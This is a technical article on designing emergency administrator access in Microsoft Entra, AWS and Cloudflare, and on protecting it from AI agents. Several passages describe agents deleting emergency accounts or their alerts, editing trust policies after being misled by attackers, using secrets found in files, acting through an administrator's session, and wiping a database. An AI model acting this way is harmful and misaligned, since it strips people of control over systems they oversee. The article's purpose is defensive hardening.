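Both accounts hold Global Administrator rights permanently, which avoids the problem of the empty approver list. They belong to no individual, since a named person may be on a plane or have left the company. For the same reason, Microsoft rules out employees' own phones as a second factor and asks staff to check at every drill that nobody has registered one. As an alternative, it accepts individual emergency accounts, which show more clearly who did what and which administrators can use remotely.

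A Conditional Access policy, Entra's term for a sign-in rule, might admit only company-managed laptops. If the service that verifies the laptops fails, the policy locks out everyone it covers. Microsoft therefore suggests putting the emergency accounts in a dedicated group and excluding that group from every policy that could block or restrict them. *Break glass account setup*, the Australian Signals Directorate's template for government systems, does the same. Emergency access then depends on membership in that group, because removing an account makes those policies apply to it again.

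Without those policies, the sign-in method has to provide most of the protection. Microsoft recommends a passkey on a hardware key, or a certificate if the company already runs a certificate service. Both resist phishing, in which a fake login page collects whatever the victim types. Staff should use the accounts only from a designated secure workstation, because the sign-in leaves a token on the machine.

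Microsoft adds that the credentials must not expire or be subject to automated cleanup. An emergency account that nobody has used for months looks like an abandoned one in the sign-in records, so an agent told to remove unused accounts could delete the emergency account while following its instructions correctly.

In Microsoft's example, the alert is a monitoring rule that searches the sign-in log for the two emergency accounts at regular intervals and sends an email or text message if it finds any sign-in. The rule, the stored log and the list of people to notify are all resources in Azure, the part of Microsoft's cloud that provides servers, storage and networks. An agent that administers these resources could delete the alert without having any rights over the emergency accounts.

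Practical 365, a website for Microsoft administrators, calls a lack of testing the "number-one failure" in emergency access. Companies lock the credentials away, then discover during a lockout that the accounts are disabled, expired or misconfigured. The site recommends a drill twice a year in a simulated outage. Microsoft's 90-day interval is better for a company whose sign-in policies change often, because any new policy may not exclude the emergency accounts.

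### When a long password stopped being enough

Microsoft's earlier advice also called for two cloud-only accounts, but they were exempt from multi-factor sign-in, so a company could rely on a long random password. That changed in October 2024, when Microsoft began to require a second factor from anyone who signed in to the main administration pages for Azure and Entra. In October 2025, it began to extend the rule to people who create, change or delete Azure resources with command-line tools and other programs. Customers could postpone the October 2025 change until July 2026 at the latest.

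Microsoft's multifactor authentication requirement applies to emergency accounts, and a company cannot exclude them from it as it can from its own policies. A passkey or a certificate satisfies the requirement. A company that has difficulty complying can ask Microsoft to lift the second stage of enforcement temporarily, but only a Global Administrator can make the request, so a company that has lost access to all of its administrator accounts cannot do so.

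A sole proprietor who works from home objected to the change on Microsoft's Tech Community forum. The owner's emergency account had a password of more than 60 characters, and its alerts went to mailboxes on several email services. After the change, the password alone would not be enough to sign in if a fire destroyed the house and every computer, phone and hardware key in it, and the business could be without email for days or weeks. The objection is fair, but registering a spare key and keeping it in another building would address it at little cost.

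The new rule helps keep agents out of emergency accounts, because an agent that searches old files may find a password but not a hardware key's private key.

However, the rule covers only user accounts. Applications have their own identities in Entra, called service principals, which sign in with a secret or a certificate and no second factor. Microsoft advises customers to move their scripts from user accounts to application identities, which is reasonable because a script cannot touch a hardware key. But the new requirement does not apply to an agent that signs in with an application's credential.

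### What a registered agent cannot hold

Before Entra Agent ID, a company had to run an agent as either a user or an ordinary application. Agent ID adds agent identities, which are created from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials, and each agent identity holds permissions. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), agent identities cannot have credentials of their own. To sign in, the blueprint presents its credential and receives a pass for one agent. The agent then exchanges the pass for a token to the service it needs.

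This makes it easy to replace the credential for many agents at once. But Compass Security, a firm that tested the system in mid-2026, points out that a thief who gets a blueprint's credential may be able to act as every agent created from it.

Microsoft bars agent identities from many of the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator (for giving other accounts powerful roles) and User Administrator (for managing people's accounts). An agent also cannot join a group that passes a role on to its members.

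A second set of limits covers Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change data in Microsoft's cloud. The blocked permissions include RoleManagement.ReadWrite.All, which covers assigning roles, and User.ReadWrite.All, which gives full control of all user accounts. An administrator can normally consent to the permissions an application requests, but Entra refuses to grant these even with that consent. This block is much stronger than an instruction to the agent, because it still works when an attacker has misled the agent or the administrator.

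The limits on agents are still changing. Microsoft at first barred agents from custom roles, which a company assembles from individual permissions. It has since dropped that rule, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to the product's documentation. A company that gives an agent a custom role should read every permission in it.

Compass tried to give agent identities 1,041 permissions across 79 Microsoft services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Compass classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous, and found that some had much the same effect as blocked permissions. Microsoft may have closed some of these gaps since, but a company should not assume that a permission is safe because Entra allows it. The Hacker News reported that in April 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw that had given holders of the agent administration role power over other applications.

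*Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* (Nair, 2026) describes two further changes that Microsoft made in November 2026. Blueprints no longer automatically receive the right to create more agent identities, so an administrator has to grant it. This closes a gap that Compass had noted. But ordinary employees can now register blueprints unless an administrator turns this off, which will probably leave many companies with more agents to audit.

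### The roles that are still open

Microsoft lists more than 80 Entra roles that agents can hold. Many, such as Printer Technician, have little to do with recovery, but others could affect it without giving an agent direct power over the emergency accounts.

*Mail and phones.* An Exchange Administrator controls the company's email and could divert or delete the alert about an emergency sign-in. Sending alerts to several email services, as the sole proprietor does, is a good defense. The Teams roles are a smaller concern, but a company that uses Teams for phone calls may need it to gather approvers.

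Microsoft's *MC1102788* (2025), a notice to customers, announced a feature for deleting backups in Microsoft 365 Backup, which covers email and documents. Agents can hold the Microsoft 365 Backup Administrator role. Before giving an agent this role, a company should check whether the role lets it use that feature, and should keep a copy of its most important data elsewhere.

*Groups.* Compass found that a Windows 365 Administrator, who mainly manages virtual desktops, can also manage security groups. If the emergency accounts are exempt from sign-in policies because they belong to an ordinary security group, an agent with this role could probably remove them from it. This may be the least obvious risk on the list, because the role's name doesn't suggest any link to emergency access.

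*Directory synchronization.* The Directory Synchronization Accounts role is meant for the software that copies on-premises accounts into Entra. An agent with this role might damage the accounts of everyday administrators. Emergency accounts that exist only in the cloud should be much safer, because the software does not copy them.

One role open to agents gives its holder administrator rights on the company's Entra-joined computers. The emergency workstation should not be a computer that an agent can control through this role.

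Companies have little reason to give an agent the AI Administrator role, which could let it take over other agents or widen their access. In Compass's tests, an AI Administrator could make every change Compass tried to a blueprint, including changes to its credentials. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by PUPUWEB, the role can also approve many permissions for applications across the company, but not the application permissions in Microsoft Graph.

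The Network Administrator role deals with how a company's offices connect to Microsoft 365, which is narrower than its name suggests. An agent that edits cloud firewalls gets that power from an Azure role, which is part of a separate system.

Compass found no limit on the Azure roles an agent identity can hold. These roles include Owner, which gives full control over the part of Azure it covers. An agent with the Owner role over the company's production systems could delete databases, change the firewall and remove the monitoring rule for the emergency accounts without holding any Entra role. Microsoft recommends assigning Azure roles only for the specific resources an agent needs, but leaves this decision to each company. The log and the alert should therefore be in a separate part of Azure where no agent has write access, including access inherited from a role assigned at a higher level.

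### Agents that run as something else

All these limits apply to identities registered as agents. Every new agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, receives an agent identity, and the customer cannot opt out, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving older Copilot Studio agents to agent identities. Agents built with other tools receive one only if the customer registers them.

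An engineer can still give an agent the secret of an ordinary application. Entra then treats the agent as that application, and an application can hold the Global Administrator role. An audit that looks only at registered agents would miss this agent. A company should list every application with powerful permissions and find out which programs use its credentials. Microsoft recommends agent identities over ordinary application identities for agents but does not require them.

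A registered agent can also act on behalf of a signed-in user, in which case Entra treats the user as the one making the request. Policies for the user apply, but sign-in policies aimed at agent identities do not. The agent's own permissions still limit its access, because Entra blocks the permission that would let it access the directory with all of the user's rights.

A coding agent on an engineer's laptop may not face even that limit. If she has signed in to Microsoft's command-line tools and the agent can run commands there, Entra treats the agent's requests as hers. She has already supplied the second factor, so the agent does not need one. If she is a Global Administrator at the time, the agent can do whatever her tools allow with that role, including change the emergency accounts.

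Dormant rights help as long as the administrator activates them only for specific tasks and on a machine without agents. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends temporary rights to agents. Temporary rights limit how long an agent can do harm, but even a very short activation may be too long, since a coding agent has wiped a database in nine seconds.

### An emergency credential for an application

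Some administrators want a second kind of emergency access that does not depend on a user account. The company would create an application identity, make it a Global Administrator and lock up its credential. Conditional Access policies for users do not apply to applications, so this route could still work if a faulty policy locked out every user.

Specialists disagree about using a service principal for emergency access. *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, a personal blog post by a Microsoft employee, reports a poll with 817 votes.

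| Is an application a good "Plan B"? | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 165 | 20.2% |
| No | 327 | 40.0% |
| Maybe | 325 | 39.8% |

*Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* summarizes a discussion in which two supporters of a backup service principal said they had used application permissions to get back into systems that were locked to all users. One added that a service provider with hundreds of customers would struggle to look after physical keys for each of them. The post tentatively favors the approach for free and developer accounts, whose owners may find it almost impossible to prove to Microsoft that the accounts are theirs. It gives only a maybe for large customers, because they have contracts and account managers.

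The best argument against the idea is that an attacker may not need the sealed credential. Administrators who manage applications can add new credentials to them, so anyone who takes over one of their accounts could create a second credential and become a Global Administrator. Registered agents cannot hold the two main roles for managing applications, but Compass found that some permissions open to them still allowed sensitive changes to applications. Other critics said the plan adds complexity and does nothing about the careless policies that cause lockouts.

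Agents make the plan riskier. A person has to touch a hardware key to sign in to an emergency user account, but an application credential is designed for software to use unattended. An agent that found the application's secret in a file could sign in immediately. The blog therefore suggests using a certificate whose private key never leaves a hardware device, with an alert whenever anyone uses the application and an independent monitor to check that the alerts still work. The device prevents the key from being copied, but an agent on the computer could still use it while the device is plugged in. An administrator could also still add another credential to the application.

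A company that has two tested emergency accounts with the right exclusions gains little from the application and adds a serious risk. A service provider with hundreds of customers has more reason to use the application, if it keeps the device unplugged in a safe and allows no agent to change applications. One participant, Michael Cramer, suggested that Microsoft build a dedicated recovery account that requires several hardware keys and is automatically exempt from sign-in policies. That would be better than either option because customers would no longer have to maintain the exemption themselves.

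### Protecting the accounts from other administrators

Placing the emergency accounts in a restricted management administrative unit keeps most Entra administrators from changing them. The unit is a container for users, devices and security groups, and only administrators with a role assigned specifically for that unit can change what is in it. Someone who manages users or groups across the whole company cannot delete a protected account, reset its password or change a protected group's members.

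The unit is especially useful against agents. Applications cannot change its contents, even with broad Microsoft Graph permissions, unless an administrator gives them a role in that unit. Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators can give themselves such a role or delete the unit, and the audit log records either action. Registered agents cannot hold either of these administrator roles, but an agent in a Global Administrator's session could take both actions.

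A company should put the emergency accounts in such a unit, along with the group that exempts them from sign-in policies, to close the gap left by the Windows 365 role. It should assign the accounts' permanent roles first, because Entra's tool for managing privileged roles does not work on users in the unit. Nobody can reset a Global Administrator's password while the account is in the unit. If the credentials for one emergency account are lost, someone has to sign in with the other and remove the first account from the unit before resetting its password.

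Other administrators can still change a protected user's mailbox settings and licenses, and they can apply device policies to a protected computer. A faulty device policy could make the emergency workstation unusable.

The unit also cannot protect Conditional Access policies, which are not users, devices or groups. Anyone who can write these policies can lock out an emergency account without changing the account, by creating a policy that does not exclude it. A person should therefore approve each policy before it takes effect. The Identity Risk Reduction Agent, which Microsoft (2026) released as a preview in November, works roughly this way. It recommends a policy that requires phishing-resistant sign-in and excludes the emergency accounts. After an administrator approves the recommendation, the policy starts in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking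 anything. A company could require the same approval and report-only stage for any agent that works on sign-in rules.

If someone deletes an account anyway, Entra keeps it in a recycle bin for 30 days. A post on Microsoft Tech Community explains how a company can require extra checks, such as a phishing-resistant key, before even a Global Administrator can empty the bin. Microsoft is also previewing a feature that blocks permanent deletion of critical objects for the first seven days.

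Entra also backs up important directory objects daily and keeps the backups for seven days, or for 30 days on a new paid plan. According to Petri's *Microsoft Finally Gives Entra ID a Backup Button*, not even a Global Administrator can delete them. This is much stronger protection than Microsoft 365 Backup offers. But an administrator must sign in to restore anything, so a company that has lost all its administrators still needs a working emergency account.

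## Amazon Web Services: emergency roles and the October 2025 outage

A company can have well-tested emergency accounts in Entra and still be locked out of Amazon Web Services (AWS), because the connection between the two can fail on its own. AWS therefore documents separate emergency paths. During an outage in Virginia in October 2025, customers had trouble signing in to the AWS web console for about an hour and a half by most of the usual methods, including some that these emergency paths rely on.

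### Accounts, roles and trust policies

A company usually splits its AWS systems among several accounts, such as one for testing and one for production, and joins them in an organization. One account, called the management account, has power over the others, which are called member accounts.

Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS permission service, distinguishes users from roles. An IAM user has a lasting password or access key, while a role has neither. People or programs assume a role for a limited time, using temporary credentials from the Security Token Service (STS). Each role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it. If the list includes someone from another account, that person can use the role to cross into the role's account.

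Most employees never need an IAM user. The company's identity provider passes them to IAM Identity Center, Amazon's central sign-in service, where they pick a role.

### The documented ways back in

AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* includes separate plans for a failed identity provider, faulty or expired federation settings, and an Identity Center failure. Other AWS guidance adds emergency access to Kubernetes, which runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster.

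| Emergency path | Failure it answers | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct federation, in which the identity provider sends staff straight to a role in an emergency account | Identity Center is down | The identity provider, IAM's permission checks, and roles and groups made in advance |
| Break-glass IAM users, who switch to emergency roles in other accounts | The identity provider is down, or its settings in AWS are wrong or expired | IAM sign-in, STS, a password and second factor, and roles that still trust these users |
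| Root user, the all-powerful original login of an account | No emergency user can sign in | Root sign-in, the place where the company keeps the password, a second factor, and the email address and phone number for resets |
| Separate role for Kubernetes clusters | The identity provider is down, or clusters no longer recognize the usual roles | IAM, STS, a second factor, an entry for the role on each cluster, and a network route |

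Direct federation is convenient because staff use their ordinary credentials, but it does not work when the identity provider is down. AWS therefore suggests break-glass users to customers who want to avoid that dependency.

Break-glass users also help when a sign-in certificate expires. AWS uses this certificate to check that sign-in messages come from the company's identity provider. If nobody replaces it in time, federation stops for everyone. An identity administrator can then sign in as a break-glass user, switch to a role in the account that manages Identity Center, and install the new certificate.

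AWS's pages differ on where break-glass users belong. One puts them in a dedicated emergency account. Elsewhere, AWS recommends the management account and adds that a company with a dedicated emergency account still needs break-glass users in the management account.

AWS offers the emergency account's root user as an alternative to named users. A customer then has only one set of credentials to manage, but several people share it, and the password vault's log is the only record of who retrieved the password. The vault can also create a circular dependency. If people sign in to it through the identity provider that has just failed, nobody can get the root password.

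Kubernetes needs its own break-glass path because each cluster has its own permissions. The older method on EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service, stores the permissions list inside the cluster, so an administrator who cannot log in cannot repair it. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* uses newer "access entries", which administrators manage from outside the cluster. A payments company tested the pattern in more than 50 accounts before moving its clusters to a different organization, and had no lockouts.

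Operators must have used their second factor within the past hour and must put their own username on the session, so that the logs show who acted. The drill includes an attempt without the second factor, which must fail. AWS says the network route is the requirement companies most often miss. Someone at home can't use a valid administrator credential if the cluster accepts connections only from the company's private network.

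### The night of October 19

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* dates the outage from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, to 2:20 p.m. the next day, about fourteen and a half hours. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use internally.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS. One piece of software writes plans listing the current addresses, and three independent copies of another piece apply them. That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it wrote the addresses for the Virginia region, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with the old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the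 region. The software could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Amazon's engineers identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had repaired some internal tools needed for the rest of the recovery, and by 2:25 they had restored the DNS records. Customers still could not reliably start new virtual servers long after that, because the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had built up a backlog it could not clear. The engineers had no established procedure for clearing it. Servers already running stayed healthy.

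The sign-in problems lasted from 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m. AWS reports the following:

- People signing in to the web console as IAM users had more authentication failures than usual.
- Customers who had set up Identity Center in Virginia could not sign in through it.
- Root users, and people whose federation used the general address signin.aws.amazon.com, got errors when they tried to log in to the console in regions outside Virginia.

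STS in Virginia also returned errors and responded slowly until 1:19 a.m., and again from 8:31 to 9:59 a.m.

AWS does not state whether customers could change permissions. The closest it comes is mentioning "IAM's impairment" in a paragraph about Redshift, its data warehouse. Redshift customers in every region could not run queries as IAM users until 1:20 a.m., because Redshift looked up user groups through IAM in Virginia. Changes to roles and policies go through the same region, so they probably failed too.

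Customers also could not open a support case until 2:40 a.m. The support system had moved to another region as planned, but faulty account data then caused it to block legitimate users.

### Which paths would have worked

AWS has not reported how customers' emergency paths performed that night, but its design documents allow a reasonable estimate. In Virginia, no emergency path was certain to work during those 94 minutes. A company with systems in other regions was more likely to have a working path, provided it had avoided the general sign-in address.

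Direct federation would probably have worked through a regional address. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* advises customers to set up their roles in advance to accept sign-ins from several regions, so that in an outage they only have to change a setting at their own identity provider. The guide also notes that Identity Center uses the general address by default even when a company has set it up in another region, so a company in Frankfurt could have had trouble too.

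A break-glass user trying to sign in at the ordinary console page might have needed several attempts or failed altogether. AWS says that when a region loses contact with IAM in Virginia, IAM users might be able to sign in at a regional page, but might not be able to use U2F, a standard for hardware security keys. It therefore makes sense to give one of the two emergency users a device that displays codes instead.

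An access key used from the command line was probably the best option, because AWS says such keys keep working indefinitely in a region that is cut off. But an access key is a string of text that an agent could find in a file. The company can keep the key in a safe and allow its user only to assume the emergency roles, which should require a second factor. Someone who copied the key could then do very little with it.

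The root user would have been no more reliable than the other paths. The Kubernetes role should have worked for clusters outside Virginia if the operator's tools contacted STS in a nearby region. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether the tools do this by default, so the company should set the region explicitly.

In early 2026, AWS began letting customers copy Identity Center's users and permissions to additional regions, so that staff can sign in there if the main region fails. The feature requires an outside identity provider, and administrators still make most changes in the main region. Customers also have to copy an encryption key to each new region, and an agent that manages encryption keys could probably block sign-in by disabling that key. The feature does not help if the identity provider fails, and AWS still advises break-glass access for that case.

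The risk remains. On November 15, 2026, connection problems in Virginia again affected Identity Center sign-ins, according to outages.live's *AWS* (2026) and Seyfferth's *AWS meldet Verbindungsprobleme in der Region US-EAST-1* (2026).

### Why the role has to exist beforehand

IAM has a single control plane, in Virginia, for all of Amazon's commercial regions. When an administrator creates a role or changes a policy, the control plane records the change and sends it to every region. Each region checks requests against its own read-only copy. If the control plane fails, the regions keep enforcing existing permissions, but nobody can add new ones.

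AWS's *Appendix A* concludes that a company should create the emergency user, attach its permissions, set its password and access key, and lock the credentials away before an outage. The company should not wait until the outage to create the user or attach the administrator permissions, although many security teams would find it safer to attach them only when needed. This is a good argument against removing all permanent rights from emergency accounts, at least on AWS. A permanent right to assume a powerful role is enough, since STS does not depend on IAM's control plane.

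While the control plane is down, a company may be unable to remove an agent's permissions, and the agent may be able to renew its temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. Staff therefore need another way to stop the agent, such as shutting down the program that runs it or cutting its network connection.

### How an agent could close or open a path

Nearly all of these paths consist of settings. An agent that can edit a role's trust policy can remove the emergency users so that they can no longer assume the role. It can also add itself. An attacker who misleads the agent would probably have it do both.

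Permission to edit federation settings is just as powerful. Deleting the settings locks out everyone who signs in through the identity provider. Replacing the certificate is worse, since AWS would then accept sign-in messages from whoever holds the matching private key.

Routine clean-up could break emergency access in AWS, as it could in Entra. For direct federation, AWS recommends creating emergency groups with no members in the identity provider, and an agent could easily mistake them for unused groups. An agent might also delete a role and recreate it under the same name. AWS warns that the new role has a different internal ID, so a cluster may no longer recognize it.

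The permission chain often runs through the deployment pipeline. AWS suggests using a pipeline to install the Kubernetes emergency role in every account on a list, and removing an account from the list when the company no longer needs the role there. An agent that can edit the list can therefore remove emergency access from a production account by deleting one entry. Companies should keep the list and its pipeline separate from any code that agents work on.

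AWS recommends giving a cluster a second administrator role, such as the pipeline's own, so that the emergency role is not the only one. The same article calls an emergency role used by automation "a standing administrative credential with a misleading name". If agents can change the pipeline, the second administrator should instead be a role that only people can use.

Amazon announced separate identities for agents on December 1, 2026. The identities should make it easier to see which agent did what, but Amazon has not yet explained how they will work with existing roles. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* notes that an agent running under a broad role still has all of that role's permissions.

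### Policies that deny the edits

A company can block these edits across all its member accounts with a service control policy (SCP). An SCP never grants anything. It sets an upper limit, as AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains, so that in a member account

permitted actions = actions granted to the user or role ∩ actions allowed by every SCP that applies to the account.

The symbol ∩ means that an action has to be in both sets. An agent may have full administrator rights in a production account, but if an SCP denies changes to the emergency role, AWS refuses the change. The limit applies even to the account's root user.

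AWS recommends a service control policy (SCP) that denies deleting or modifying the emergency roles in member accounts. The policy should also protect the federation settings and, if the company has a dedicated emergency account, the users in it. It needs an exception for a role that maintains these resources. If that role belongs to a pipeline that an agent can edit, the agent can use the exception to delete or modify what the policy protects.

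A badly written SCP can also block an emergency role in a member account. AWS advises making sure that emergency roles can bypass such controls. The exemption has to be in place before an emergency, because SCPs can't be changed while their control plane in Virginia is down. AWS suggests having the identity provider tag a person's session and writing the SCP to exempt tagged sessions. This fails if the identity provider is down, and an agent that can assign the tag also gets the exemption.

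SCPs do not apply to the management account, so a faulty SCP cannot lock out the break-glass users there in an emergency. But SCPs also cannot protect those users from an agent with administrator rights in the same account.

Such an agent could also undo the protection everywhere else by turning off SCPs for the organization. AWS would then detach all of them, and turning SCPs back on would not reattach them. AWS also attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess by default. If someone removes it without a replacement, every action in the member accounts fails, including those of the emergency roles.

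Agents should therefore have no rights in the management account, not even read access, since the names of the emergency users and their roles would help an attacker. The rule also has to cover indirect access. No role in the management account should trust an account where agents work, no pipeline that agents can edit should deploy to it, and administrators should not sign in to it from a laptop with a coding agent. These limits should cause companies little inconvenience, because AWS lets them delegate many organization-wide tasks to a member account, where SCPs do apply.

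AWS is also testing, with a limited number of customers, a version of its service in which Amazon manages the SCPs. One of them, "BlockOrgEscape", denies actions such as closing the account, and the customer cannot change it. This creates a real trust boundary because no agent at the customer's company could gain the power to remove the policy.

### Deleting the root users' credentials

Each member account can have its own root user, with a password and sometimes an access key. A company with 50 accounts may have 50 sets of these credentials, some held by people who have forgotten about them. AWS now lets the company delete them all centrally.

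A few repairs still require root powers, such as removing a storage policy that denies access to everyone. To make these repairs, an administrator in the management account, or in a member account the company has designated, can open a temporary root session. According to AWS re:Post, a session lasts at most 15 minutes and covers one type of task. One of these tasks is restoring a member account's root credentials.

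Deletion clearly helps against an agent that searches old files, because a deleted access key is useless. But every member account now depends more on the management account. If both the management account and the delegated one are inaccessible, nobody can open a root session or restore a root password.

The October outage suggests that companies lose little by deleting root credentials. Root sign-in also failed, so 50 root passwords would not have been a dependable alternative. Most companies that use agents should delete the credentials, but only after checking a few details that could surprise them in an emergency.

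According to AWS, the root user of the management account cannot open these temporary sessions. The break-glass users in that account need explicit permission in advance to open them. AWS also requires the company to turn on a separate setting before member accounts can recover deleted credentials. Some companies have an SCP that denies everything to root users, which also blocks the temporary sessions unless the company adds an exception. A company that relies on the root user of a dedicated emergency account has to leave that account's credentials in place.

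No agent should be able to open a root session, even though these sessions have a short time limit. A storage policy that looks faulty to an agent may be what prevents everyone, including the agent, from deleting the logs.

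## Cloudflare, 2025: emergency access that depended on Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. Its engineers protect their own tools with the security products the company sells, which run on the same network. When the network failed twice in late 2025, engineers had trouble reaching the tools they needed to repair it. Cloudflare has since widened its emergency access, which should speed up the next repair but may also give agents more ways to obtain that access.

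### Two outages in three weeks

In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traces the first outage to a change in database permissions. The change doubled the size of a file Cloudflare uses to recognize bots. The file became too big for the core proxy, the software that handles requests to the network, so the proxy returned errors instead of web pages.

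A new version of the file went out every five minutes. At first some versions were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' systems, also went down by coincidence, and this made some engineers more suspicious of an attack. Engineers were not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37 UTC, about two hours after they began investigating.

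Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published a month later, puts the serious failure at about two hours and ten minutes. Prince's longer timeline runs from 11:28 to 14:30, when most traffic was flowing again, though some services took until 17:06 to recover.

The second outage, on December 5, lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that the affected customers accounted for 28% of its web traffic, although the later plan refers to 28% of applications. Engineers had used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule, to turn off an internal testing tool. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the killswitch on that type of rule before, and doing so triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

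Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still favors killswitches, but warns that every reliability feature adds complexity and can cause unforeseen failures. Emergency access carries the same risk, which is a good reason to test each emergency tool on every kind of failure it is meant to handle.

### Engineers and customers locked out

Cloudflare acknowledged that in both outages its security systems slowed the repair by keeping staff from the tools they needed. The company has not said which tools or how much time it lost. Prince does explain that on November 18, most sign-ins through Access, the product that checks who someone is before letting them open an internal application, failed from the start of the outage. People who had already signed in could carry on.

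Access relies on a data store called Workers KV, which relied on the failed proxy. At 13:05, engineers switched both to an older version of the proxy, which had the same fault but was less affected by it. Some of Cloudflare's engineers could still get in and make changes, which left them better off than Facebook's engineers in 2021, whose backup network failed along with the main one.

Customers had a similar problem. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard, where they change their settings, uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human. Turnstile was down, so customers without an open session could not log in. The dashboard recovered at 13:10 but became unreliable again from 14:40 to 15:30 because so many people were trying to log in at once. An emergency login service therefore needs enough capacity for everyone who will need it in the same hour.

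Customers with API tokens, which software uses instead of logging in, could still get through. Agents often use such tokens, so they could have kept working while the customer's staff were locked out. AWS customers face the same risk when the control plane is down. The reverse can also happen. According to outages.live's *Cloudflare Access Issue* (2026), a faulty release of Access on November 19, 2026 broke some sign-ins that used service tokens. A company that depends on Cloudflare should have an open session or a sealed token ready as well as a login.

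### How to find a circular dependency

To find circular dependencies, an engineer lists what each repair tool needs, then what each of those things needs, and so on. A chain may end at something that needs nothing more from the company, such as a key in a drawer. If it instead returns to something already in the chain, the dependency is circular.

Suppose that during the November 18 outage, engineers could replace the bad file only with a tool that required them to sign in through Access. The sign-in requirement is an assumption, since Cloudflare has not named the tools, but Access, Workers KV and the proxy did depend on each other as shown.

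| Item | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Tool that replaces the bad file | A sign-in through Access |
| Access | Workers KV |
| Workers KV | The core proxy |
| Core proxy | A bot file it can read |
| Bot file it can read | Tool that replaces the bad file |

The last row leads back to the first, so only someone with an open session can start the repair. To break this circular dependency, the company adds a backup login for the tool. It needs a hardware key, a small login server on another company's network and a script that connects the two.

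Real lists are much longer and have many such alternatives, so it is easier to start with what would still work in the outage. The engineer marks those items, then marks each item whose dependencies are all marked, and repeats this until no more can be marked. Where an item has alternative dependencies, only one of them needs to be marked. Here the engineer first marks the key, the server and the script. The first pass adds the backup login, and later passes add the tool, the readable file, the proxy, Workers KV and finally Access. This is also the order in which to restore them.

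Now suppose the only copy of the script is in the company's code repository, which staff open through Access. The engineer can no longer mark the script at the start, so the backup login and everything after it can't be marked either. The emergency route now has its own circular dependency. Keeping a copy of the script on a designated emergency laptop would fix this, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

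The hard part is making the list complete. GitHub, which stores its own code on github.com, describes how a repair script can depend on the site it is supposed to repair. The script may download a tool from GitHub, run an installed tool that checks GitHub for updates, or call another internal service that downloads from GitHub. GitHub used to rely on each team to review its own scripts, but it discovered many dependencies only during an incident.

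The machines also serve customers, so GitHub could not block its own site on them. Its engineers instead built a tool that isolates the deployment script and filters only that script's network requests. It blocks requests that could create a circular dependency, reports which command made them and lists every site the script contacted. Unlike Meta's BellJar, which cuts off a whole test machine, GitHub's tool can run during ordinary deployments and catch a new dependency when it first appears.

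*Procrustes-Bering-Sheaft* (2026) describes software that builds such a list from traces, which are records of services calling each other, and then simulates failures. It shows unknown or conflicting evidence instead of guessing. But somebody still has to run the emergency tool, because a tool unused for months leaves no recent traces.

The list should include people and outside companies. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), which covers ransomware in manufacturing, notes that a factory may need a supplier's confirmation or a manual sign-off before it can produce anything, even after its software is restored. The list should also include email, which is easy to forget. On November 28, 2026, Cloudflare had delays sending password resets and sign-in codes, according to outages.live's *Email Delivery Delays* (2026).

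It also helps to record which dependencies are essential. Huawei's cloud business marks these as "strong" and restores them first. *Managing Service Dependency for Cloud Reliability* (2022) reports that the company's dependency system cut recovery time by over 60% and exposed more than ten unnecessary dependencies. Removing an unnecessary dependency is better than building a way around it, because removal leaves nothing extra to maintain or guard.

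### The repair program

In *Code Orange*, Cloudflare promised to remove circular dependencies or let staff bypass them quickly, while keeping its security requirements. In May 2026, it reported that the work was complete. Only a handful of people had been able to use its old emergency paths, which reached only some of the tools. The company audited the tools it needs for monitoring its network, finding faults and making changes. It then built backup authorization for 18 key services, with new emergency scripts and proxies (programs that relay an engineer's connection to a tool).

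Staff first practiced in small teams. Then, on April 7, 2026, more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering department. A separate team practiced keeping customers informed.

A drill of this size can reveal problems that a small one would miss, such as a login server that cannot handle 200 people logging in at once. It also shows whether engineers who did not build the emergency tools can use them. But even a two-hour drill for 200 people takes 400 working hours, and it puts emergency credentials on many machines. Small drills every few months and a large one each year would be a reasonable compromise for most companies. Cloudflare has not published how long its engineers took to get access on April 7, or which paths failed, so there is no public evidence yet of how much faster the next repair would be.

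Another part of the program could slow repairs. Both outages began with a configuration change that reached the whole network within seconds, so Cloudflare now releases most such changes gradually and checks for errors along the way. This should prevent many outages, but the December 5 fix spread in about a minute because it used the same fast system. A company that slows its changes will probably want a fast route for emergency fixes, and should keep agents away from that route as carefully as from an emergency account.

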